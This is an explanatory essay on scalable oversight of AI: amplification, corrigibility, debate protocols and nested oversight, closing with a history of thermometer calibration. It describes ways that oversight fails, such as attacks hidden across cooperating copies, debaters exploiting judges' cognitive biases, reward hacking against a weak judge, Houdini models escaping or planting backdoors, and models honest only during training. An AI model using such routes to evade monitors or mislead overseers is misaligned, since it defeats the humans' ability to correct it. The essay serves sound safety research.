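Christiano's simplest example is an agent that fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can filter out the phrase. Under meta-execution, separate copies would each read a single word, and other copies would work out the sentence's meaning from their reports. An attacker would then have to get the system to produce the phrase while it works. The copies can make this difficult by randomly varying their wording, but that would not protect an agent that fails on a common phrase such as "one more".

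An argument that persuades people when it shouldn't is harder to defend against. Splitting it into words doesn't help, because someone eventually has to decide whether the conclusion follows. Christiano proposes that the agent review a record outlining each step of its own reasoning and ask whether those steps should have convinced it. If a single step was at fault, the group can break that step down further. But the record may also be misleading. An attacker could write an argument that convinces the agent both directly and through the record of its reasoning, the record of its review of that record, and so on without end. Security amplification could never make attacking the agent harder than finding such an argument.

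Christiano called this a fixed point and was unsure whether it would be a failure. He could imagine a plainly wrong argument that passed at every level but struggled to construct a believable example. He thought an argument that survives so much scrutiny may be "convincing for endorsed reasons". He reached a similar conclusion about faulty intuitions. If an intuition still seems right after the agent has varied the details, looked for reasons to distrust it and weighed it against other evidence, it is unclear on what grounds anyone could call it a vulnerability.

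This is a large concession about the safety criterion. In Christiano's account, a person has judged an argument wrongly if, after fully understanding how she came to accept it, she would not think she should have been persuaded. Because that standard refers only to her own judgement, an argument that passes at every level can't be counted as wrong.

Whether this concession is acceptable depends on why safety has no agreed definition. If some answers are unsafe as a matter of fact, the standard isn't enough, because an argument that ten times the usual dose is harmless could survive any amount of scrutiny, and the dose would still poison the patient. If the definition is contested, one careful reviewer may still believe that machines should never give medical advice while another still rejects that view, and amplification would make each of them more consistent without resolving their disagreement.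 The concession does the least harm when the matter is undecided, because a judgement that people still endorse after long reflection may then be a reasonable way to settle it.

Meta-execution also faces a more technical objection. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eric Langlois, who won $3,000 of it, argued that any group flexible enough to answer general questions could probably run any computer program, including one an attacker had hidden in the input. Each copy would handle a harmless fragment, and together they would carry out the attack. Hackers do something similar when they take over a machine by rearranging pieces of code already on it. William Saunders added that copies with a narrow view may be worse at noticing such an attack.

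Christiano later granted that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. Even if security amplification worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the person, and training could introduce new ones.

### Corrigibility in place of a definition

Nobody can scrutinise every argument indefinitely, so Christiano needed a criterion that agents could apply at each step. His *Corrigibility* (2017) proposes that developers aim for corrigible agents, meaning roughly agents that are honest with their overseers, accept correction and help people find mistakes. He says such an agent would, among other things, help people find out whether its developers built the right AI, stay informed about its behaviour and keep effective control of their resources.

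The advantage of corrigibility is that it doesn't require an agent to know what is safe or what its overseer values most. An agent doesn't need a deep understanding of human values to predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want to be lied to. Christiano expected these predictions to improve as the agent became more capable.

Christiano also claimed that a roughly corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible. Most agents with slightly wrong goals would build successors that share those goals, so the error would persist or grow. But a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it has misunderstood some of them, it knows that the overseer would want the misunderstanding reduced. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small misstep in a ravine leads back to the path. If he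 is right, developers need only a good enough account of corrigibility, and amplification can correct the remaining errors.

The ravine comparison is attractive because it replaces the question of whether an agent is safe, which nobody can answer, with whether it is improving. But overseers with different admissible definitions of safety will correct the same agent in different directions. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that an overseer might prefer each state in a long series of small changes to the one before it and still end up somewhere terrible.

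Corrigibility is itself hard to define. Christiano gave even odds that the concept has a clean version that people can state in advance and that would matter for analysing AI systems. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that nobody had pinned the concept down or had a training method that would ensure corrigibility. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) adds that if agents with roughly the right values would also tend to correct themselves, corrigibility would have no special advantage over teaching an AI human values directly.

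### Can an agent learn corrigibility in small pieces?

The largest share of Christiano's prize, $5,000, went to Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) and the discussion around it. Dai starts with the example of a skilled translator, who can't explain everything she knows about French and uses much of that knowledge only when she reads a whole sentence. If a group splits the sentence into words, it loses her skill and ends up with something like a dictionary. Christiano had accepted this loss and hoped the group could learn what it lacked from outside sources.

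Dai argued that people's understanding of helpfulness works in the same way. To interpret a request well, a person relies on a sense of what the user means, what she would object to, and when to check with her. An agent that learned only from fragments would take instructions too literally, but one that learned from whole conversations would be exposed to the attacks that splitting was meant to prevent. Outside teachers don't solve this, because the agent could manipulate a teacher in a long conversation and would learn too little from a short one.

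In his reply, Christiano separated corrigibility from competence. If a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks into a bank without realising she would object, he counts this as a mistake but not a failure of corrigibility. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft to avoid correction. He hoped to find a simple core of reasoning that never works against its overseer and becomes better at understanding people as amplification proceeds. He called Dai's objection "reasonable but not decisive", and said he had no simple definition of corrigibility.

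The distinction answers part of the objection, but it also means that corrigibility guarantees less. Any reasonable definition of safety counts an AI that robs a bank as unsafe, whatever the AI intended. Corrigibility in this narrower sense makes it more likely that people can find and repair mistakes, but it doesn't identify which outputs are safe.

### Can a group of corrigible agents go wrong?

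Christiano doubted that a group of corrigible members must itself be corrigible. Habits and ideas compete to spread within a large group, and the winners may be ones that resist correction. A group can also go wrong through a series of innocent questions. One copy asks what the user wants and receives a description of her values. Another asks which action is best according to that description. The group is now pursuing its own guess about her values, and if the guess is wrong, it has a reason to stop her from interfering.

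A better question is what to do given that the description is only the current best guess about her values, because the answer can then include checking with her. But whoever trains the system has to know which of these questions is dangerous. Christiano thought that existing methods of amplification might deal with the spread of bad habits, but that avoiding dangerous questions would require a better theory of corrigibility. Developers therefore need to understand corrigibility before they can rely on it in place of a definition of safety.

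Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point in 2018. He imagined agents who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, before another takes over. Together they have to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. They might succeed by following rules that none of them understands, but then their good intentions would not affect how the group used the invention.

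Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that Christiano could adjust his scheme to answer each objection, but each adjustment seemed to make another problem worse. His main example was imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but a machine able to produce one would have to be extremely capable, and therefore dangerous before the scheme had begun. A cruder copy would be easier to make, but if it only has to be good enough that people can't tell it from the original, it could contain any fault that people can't detect. Yudkowsky compared this to a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it isn't also using the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

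Christiano agreed that a group of aligned agents can be unaligned and that exact imitation is unrealistic. He argued that a group goes wrong when something in it pursues a harmful goal, and that merely combining agents doesn't create such a goal. He planned to start with weak agents that had no such goals and combine them in ways that introduced none. A stronger, amplified overseer would examine the inner workings of each new model during its training. An imperfect copy might then be less capable than the original without being hostile.

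Christiano called this kind of oversight a hard problem and said that proof it was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed. Yudkowsky had not shown that every version of the scheme must fail, but Christiano had not produced one that met all the objections together. Both thought it was an open question whether people can divide difficult thinking into small steps without losing sight of its purpose, and Christiano wanted to settle it by experiment.

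Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues against the image of the ravine itself. Engineers can fix only the flaws they can see. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship on a lake but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm ten years later. The builders soon fix the leaks that show up on the lake. After that, more testing there doesn't help, and they need a theory of storms. A nearly corrigible AI can report the faults it notices in itself, but it is no better than its developers at predicting how it will behave once it is much more capable.

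Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail. He bases that estimate on imagining designs that would pass every available test and later go wrong, an exercise he admits could exaggerate the danger. Independently of that estimate, he points out that an agent may look more corrigible after each round either because it is improving or because the tests can't reveal its remaining faults.

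### What became of the programme

Christiano turned to a narrower problem that he thought had much the same core difficulties. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what a set of security cameras will show. A plan that tampers with the cameras could produce perfect pictures while something terrible happens out of view. The aim is to get the model to reveal what it knows. Christiano preferred this problem because its goal is much clearer. Whether someone has tampered with a camera is a matter of fact, while people may never agree on whether an agent is being helpful.

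Other researchers kept working on corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) gives a method for turning nearly any goal into one that allows updates through designated channels. This property is precise enough to study mathematically, but it covers much less than Christiano's original list, which also included keeping people informed and helping them make better decisions. Max Harms, who wants developers to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) separates a related part of the programme, the idea of agents that do only what their overseers would want, from the cycle of amplification and training.

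Christiano has since changed direction. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he announced that he was again leading the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for ways to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. He did not mention amplification. With a good explanation, he argued, researchers could discover that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, which they could never learn from its answers during training alone. He gave the centre about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake the researchers.

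## Debate and nested oversight: weaker judges supervising stronger models

Amplification relies on a person to split a hard question into parts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed leaving that work to two AI models that argue against each other in front of a weaker human judge. Each model states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

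In their example, the judge asks two models where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither the passport nor the express service. The debate continues until one model no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up. The debate follows a single line of argument, but if both models argue as well as possible, the outcome is evidence about all the lines they could have taken. Similarly, a novice can tell which of two Go players is probably stronger by counting the score at the end of a game.

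### What the judge has to get right

Irving and colleagues compare debate with the classes of problems in complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires. A judge H who works alone can settle only problems that she can solve in a reasonable time, a class called P. If Alice supplies an answer x and the judge only has to check it, the judge can settle the larger class NP. If Bob may then reply with an objection y, Alice wins on question q when

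there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts (q, x, y).

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough rounds, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims 78,500. She then has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge can then settle the dispute by testing that number, without counting all the primes below one million.

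This works only if the judge gets the last small step right. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit with s logic gates could answer the question, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the transcript, which is about 23 bits for a million gates. This saves the judge much work, but the verdict can then depend on very few judgements.

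### Arguments that nobody can refute

Bob also has to know where Alice's mistake is. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both models know from a fast test that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. To refute her, Bob must name the range that does, and no known method can find it in a reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, one that both debaters know is flawed although neither can find the flaw. Such arguments appeared without prompting in earlier experiments on debate.

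*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. The judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice gains when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger.

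If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. His estimates imply that Alice's overall claim is false, and she can't point to a subclaim on which he is badly wrong, so she gains very little from the obfuscation.

Some honest arguments lose under these rules too, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. An honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and can settle all its parts. Bob can, on average, beat a dishonest Alice with not much more computation than she uses. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its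 main theorem, which three of the researchers later found and corrected.

The same three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose Alice defends a statistical method by arguing that most of the 99 papers about it support it, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the method, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random, with about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If she had named only 50 papers, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he can show this.

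A claim about one paper may need its own debate. With three levels of claims like Alice's 66 out of 99, if Alice lies, Bob reaches a false statement at the bottom at least one time in 64. About 300 repetitions would therefore expose a lie 99 per cent of the time, whereas checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

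Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of yes-or-no answers whose reasoning is hidden. They point out that all earlier theory of debate does this, and conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption.

### When the last step is a judgement about safety

In these theorems the black box is never wrong, because its answers define what is right. This does no harm if the last step is to test whether a number is prime. But suppose Alice and Bob debate whether it was safe for a chatbot to recommend tea with honey for a three-week cough. Bob says that a long cough can be a sign of serious illness and that the answer didn't mention a doctor. Alice says that most such coughs clear up on their own and that the user asked only for relief. They may agree on every medical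 fact and still disagree about whether a chatbot may give this advice without a referral. A reviewer who thinks machines should never give medical advice will side with Bob, and another reasonable reviewer will side with Alice, although neither debater has lied. Debate then returns what the judge would accept, so a different judge may give a different result.

Stability doesn't solve this problem, because it protects a conclusion from small chances of error in each subclaim. A judge with a different admissible definition of safety may disagree about every subclaim that depends on the definition.

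*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar objection about research on AI safety. Debate and related methods assume that one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. But experts may still disagree about some of those questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is secretly working against its developers. Splitting the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether they are. The paper adds that debate can't yet combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

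*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a way for debate to tolerate some bad judgements. One debater, Bob, may overturn the judge's answers on a small share of questions, say 1 per cent, and the other, Alice, wins only if her argument survives whichever ones he chooses. However, trained debaters may steer towards strange questions on which people err far more often than usual. A reader asked how to measure the judges' error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply suggested comparing judges with larger and more expert teams, or raising the share Bob may overturn until the debates stop being useful and then lowering it a little. The second method measures how much error the debates can tolerate rather than how much the judges make.

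Debate can still improve a decision that ends in a value judgement. A good opponent would point out that a long cough can be serious and that a worried person who gets no help may look for worse advice elsewhere, which someone reviewing the tea answer may not have considered. Developers can also write one admissible definition of safety into the question, for example by asking whether an answer is safe under the rule that medical advice must include a referral. The remaining questions are then mostly factual, and debate handles those better.

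### How people judge

Judges usually have an opinion before a debate starts, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, can keep the arguments from changing it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from a language model. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They were right 55 per cent of the time by themselves and 71 per cent after talking to the model. The model's original answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so the participants would have done better by always accepting them.

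Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which is a very simple form of debate. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, where oversight matters most. In a second study, people checked a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that safety reviewers may start with a similar bias, because they may expect a very capable model to behave safely too.

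Full debates produced a clearer benefit in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and people chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but it didn't improve when a single model argued for one side. The rise calls for some caution, because about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, and accuracy would have risen to about 50 per cent if the debates had only left everyone guessing. When several people judged together and cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent.

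Debaters can also win by using rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories in which one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, padding, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. They worked for the model accusing the innocent suspect as well as the one accusing the culprit, but the study was too small to show which tricks worked best. Liu and colleagues had already discarded tricks that failed to sway any of six language models, which may have made the effect larger. But training a debater to win would probably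 also select for effective tricks.

### How weaker models judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker models to judge stronger ones. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, though the drop could be due to chance. Adding more model judges brought no significant improvement, as one would expect if their errors are correlated.

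*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three pairs, cutting the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and all the tasks had checkable answers.

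A model that trains against a fixed judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed high for much longer. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key, which reached 77.3 per cent.

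This success depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, so it must have defeated many correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy, but without it they could not have seen that the judge's approval and the quality of the solutions were diverging. A developer using the same method to train for a disputed kind of safety could not make this measurement.

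### A ladder of overseers

If a weaker model can supervise a slightly stronger one, the stronger one might then supervise the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested oversight and estimate how often it would succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to enforce the rules, and a Houdini, which tries to get around them. Each model receives separate ratings for the two roles, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

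1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Houdini with a 400-point lead in the game therefore wins ten times out of eleven. Engels and colleagues also measured how each rating changes with a model's general ability. Their measure of general ability was the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. A model needs some minimum ability to play a game at all, and above some higher level extra ability no longer helps. They assume the rating rises in a straight line between these two levels.

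In a ladder with n steps, the first Guard oversees a model 1/n of the way up to the target. That model becomes the next Guard, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. More steps make each one easier but add opportunities to fail. Engels and colleagues find the best number of steps by calculating the product for every n from 1 to 20.

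The figures below are invented. They assume that the target's general ability is 800 points above the first Guard's, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either role's rating. The Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability in one game and no advantage in the other.

| Steps | Chance of passing each step, with advantage | Chance of passing all steps, with advantage | Chance of passing all steps, without advantage |
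|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

Four steps are best when the game favours the Guard, and five are almost as good. When the game favours neither side, a single step is best, and even that nearly always fails. Using more than one step therefore helps only if oversight is easier than evasion for models of equal ability.

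Engels and colleagues applied the method to four games. The table gives their estimates for a target 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | How the overseer wins | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge picks the answer listed as correct | 51.7% |
| Mafia | The villagers identify and vote out a hidden killer | 13.5% |
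| Backdoor Code | The attacker fails to produce a working backdoor that escapes the inspector's notice | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A narrator model rules that an AI has not escaped from its company | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random in Debate would be right half the time, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. All four rates fall further as the target becomes stronger. The games are simplified, and the Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to misbehave, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to how real oversight would perform.

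Each game also has a defined winner. The killer's identity is fixed from the start, a backdoor either works or it doesn't, and even in Wargames the narrator answers a definite question. The figures therefore measure how well weaker models enforce a known criterion, not how hard it is to choose one. If the first Guard works from one admissible definition of safety, nested oversight will at best pass that definition on, even if every step succeeds.

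The calculation also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy Guard once the previous Guard has beaten it. But catching a model in a game doesn't change what it will do as a Guard. If an early Guard wrongly trusts a model, that model can approve its successors whatever they do, and the reports from higher up the ladder may look normal.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use several weak overseers side by side instead of in nested levels. Each overseer scores the actions a strong model is considering, as well as a cautious default such as doing nothing. The system adds up how far each action's scores differ from the default's, multiplies the total by a caution setting, and subtracts the result from the strong model's score for that action. It then takes the action with the highest remaining score. The overseers don't have to agree on what a good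 action is.

The caution setting rises after every violation and falls slightly after every safe action. If the developer's target is one violation in 20 actions, each rise is 19 times as large as each fall, so the setting is steady when violations occur at that rate. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate won't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In their tests on programming tasks and text-based games, violation rates came close to the targets. But the system needs feedback after each action on whether a violation occurred. The proof also assumes that enough caution eventually prevents violations. If the default is to refuse medical questions and the developer counts refusals as unsafe, more caution will produce more violations, and the guarantee no longer applies.

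## Thermometers and fuel gauges: testing instruments without an independent standard

A ladder of overseers starts with one that nobody has checked against a trusted standard. The first thermometer makers were in the same position. They had no reliable thermometer to compare theirs with, and nobody could say exactly what temperature was. Yet over about two centuries, scientists turned crude glass tubes into instruments that agreed to within a fraction of a degree. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes this work in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

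In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked his thermometers by his own standard. One remedy is to mark the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the distance between the marks into equal steps. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, gives the readings of three thermometers marked this way.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
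|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at the two ends only because their makers set them to agree there. In between they differ by up to 24 degrees, since the liquids expand in different ways. Chang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws):

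1. We want to measure a quantity X, here temperature, that we can't observe directly.
2. We can observe another quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury, and infer X from it.
3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y).
4. To test the law we would have to know the values of both X and Y, but we have no other way to find X.

Developers face the same problem if X is how safe a model is and Y is its benchmark score.

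An operationalist holds that each of the three types of thermometer defines its own kind of temperature, so none of them is wrong. A conventionalist picks one as the standard, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist thinks there is a true temperature and that at most one type shows it. Someone who says a benchmark measures "safety as this benchmark defines it" is an operationalist. This position avoids the problem of nomic measurement, but anyone who holds it can't say that a better benchmark would be closer to the truth.

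### Looking for fixed points

Thermometer makers first needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. According to NYU's slides, early candidates included a candle flame, the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. Boiling water looked more promising. But in 1776, when the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to bring order to the subject, even the best thermometers gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

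Air pressure caused part of the disagreement, and the committee dealt with that by recommending a standard pressure. The rest was harder to remove. The Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc found that water grew more than a degree hotter between its first bubbles and a full boil. He suspected that dissolved air was responsible, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out. The purified water reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled. The boiling temperature also depended on the material of the vessel. The chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac measured 101.2°C in glass and 100.0°C in metal.

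Henry Cavendish, who sat on the committee, proposed holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, which worked much better. When water boiled at over 105°C in a specially treated vessel, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100. About a century later, John Aitken discovered that steam could cool well below its usual condensing temperature if the air contained no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed because earlier experiments used ordinary, dusty air.

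The scientists who relied on boiling water and steam therefore had some luck. Dirty vessels, dissolved air and dust kept the temperatures steady, although the scientists didn't understand this. When they could find a cause of variation, they removed it or corrected for it, and they ignored the small variations that remained.

### Regnault's test

Fixed points determine the ends of a thermometer's scale but not the readings between them. De Luc tested those readings by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, so the best thermometer reads 50. On the 80-degree scale he used, a mixture that should have been at 40 gave 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. Mercury came closest, and De Luc concluded that nature had supplied it for making thermometers.

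De Luc's argument assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. Theories of heat at the time contradicted this. John Dalton's theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Nobody could decide between the theories without a good thermometer.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault argued that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He called this requirement comparability, and he tested for it rather than trying to find out which type was right. He built thermometers of the same type with some detail changed, such as the glass in mercury thermometers, and compared their readings. The table gives some of his results in °C.

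| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference between the two mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Mercury thermometers failed because glass expands too, and different kinds of glass expand by different amounts. Air thermometers passed when Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities and found that their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even at 340°C.

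The test requires no theory of heat. Its main assumption is what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. No experiment can prove this principle, but without it a disagreement between thermometers would not count against any of them.

We learn more when thermometers fail this test than when they pass it. If two mercury thermometers read 360.5 and 354 in the same bath, at least one is wrong. Two air thermometers that agree could still both be wrong, and dummy thermometers with needles glued at 20 would agree perfectly. Regnault could rule out stuck readings because his thermometers rose when things felt hotter. Their agreement was also stronger evidence because he had varied the glass and the density of the air, which might have changed the readings. Agreement between two identical thermometers would have been weak evidence,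 as is agreement between two copies of one language model.

Regnault's procedure was partly circular, because he used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes of his air thermometers. This was reasonable because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers worked well at moderate temperatures. He could still have missed an error common to both instruments, but it would have been small.

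He was also fortunate to get a clear result. According to NYU's slides, every type might have failed, or several might have passed but disagreed with one another. At about 320°C, a thermometer containing an acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer. If acid-gas thermometers had agreed among themselves as well as air thermometers did, he could not have used the test to choose between the two types.

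Better evidence came later from physics. William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined a temperature scale that does not depend on the properties of any one substance. He and James Joule then found that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes, as *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* records. They could hardly have done this work without existing thermometers.

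### Improving a standard by using it

Chang calls this way of making progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he says he came to the idea after getting stuck, because he needed a theory of heat to trust a thermometer and a thermometer to trust the theory. The solution was to accept an uncertain thermometer provisionally and see what people could learn with it.

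People first judged temperature by feel. They noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose in hot surroundings and fell in cold ones. Such a tube, without numbers, is called a thermoscope, and people accepted it because it mostly agreed with what they felt. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bucket of lukewarm water, the first hand feels cold and the second feels warm. A thermoscope gives one reading for the bucket. Because its readings were more consistent, scientists let it overrule the sensations that had first persuaded them to use it.

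A later standard may contradict an earlier one, but under Chang's "principle of respect" it should agree with the earlier one as far as is plausible. If a thermoscope had shown ice as hotter than fire, people would have thrown it away rather than doubt their senses.

An example Chang takes from the instrument maker Daniel Fahrenheit shows how iteration can remove an error. Suppose we mix a hot and a cold liquid and want to know the mixture's temperature. The vessel also exchanges heat with the liquid, so it should start at the mixture's temperature, which is what we are trying to find. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating the experiment.

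To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the mixture would be at 70 degrees without the vessel, that our first guess is 60, and that the vessel takes a quarter as much heat as the liquid to warm by one degree. The first reading is (4 × 70 + 60)/5 = 68. With the vessel at 68, the next reading is 69.6, and the one after that is 69.92. If w is the share of each reading that comes from the vessel, then

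new reading = (1 − w) × true temperature + w × previous reading,

and each round multiplies the error by w, which here is one fifth. The iteration converges because most of each reading comes from the liquid. If w were 1, every reading would be 60. The results would look perfectly stable, and the experimenter would have learned nothing. A series of AI models is in much the same position if each learns what "safe" means only from its predecessor's labels.

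Epistemic iteration in general has no fixed formula like this one. Chang says it can reach a dead end, as alchemy did, and researchers then have to start again from somewhere else.

### Does success show more than coherence?

As a coherentist, Chang holds that beliefs support one another, with none serving as a foundation for the rest. Coherentism has trouble explaining how a consistent set of beliefs differs from a consistent story, and Chang responds by treating coherentism as an account of how knowledge improves. NYU's slides quote his view that truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement", since nobody can compare a temperature reading with the true temperature. But scientists can tell whether a new standard is more precise, more consistent or wider in scope than the old one, and Chang defines progress as improvement of this kind.

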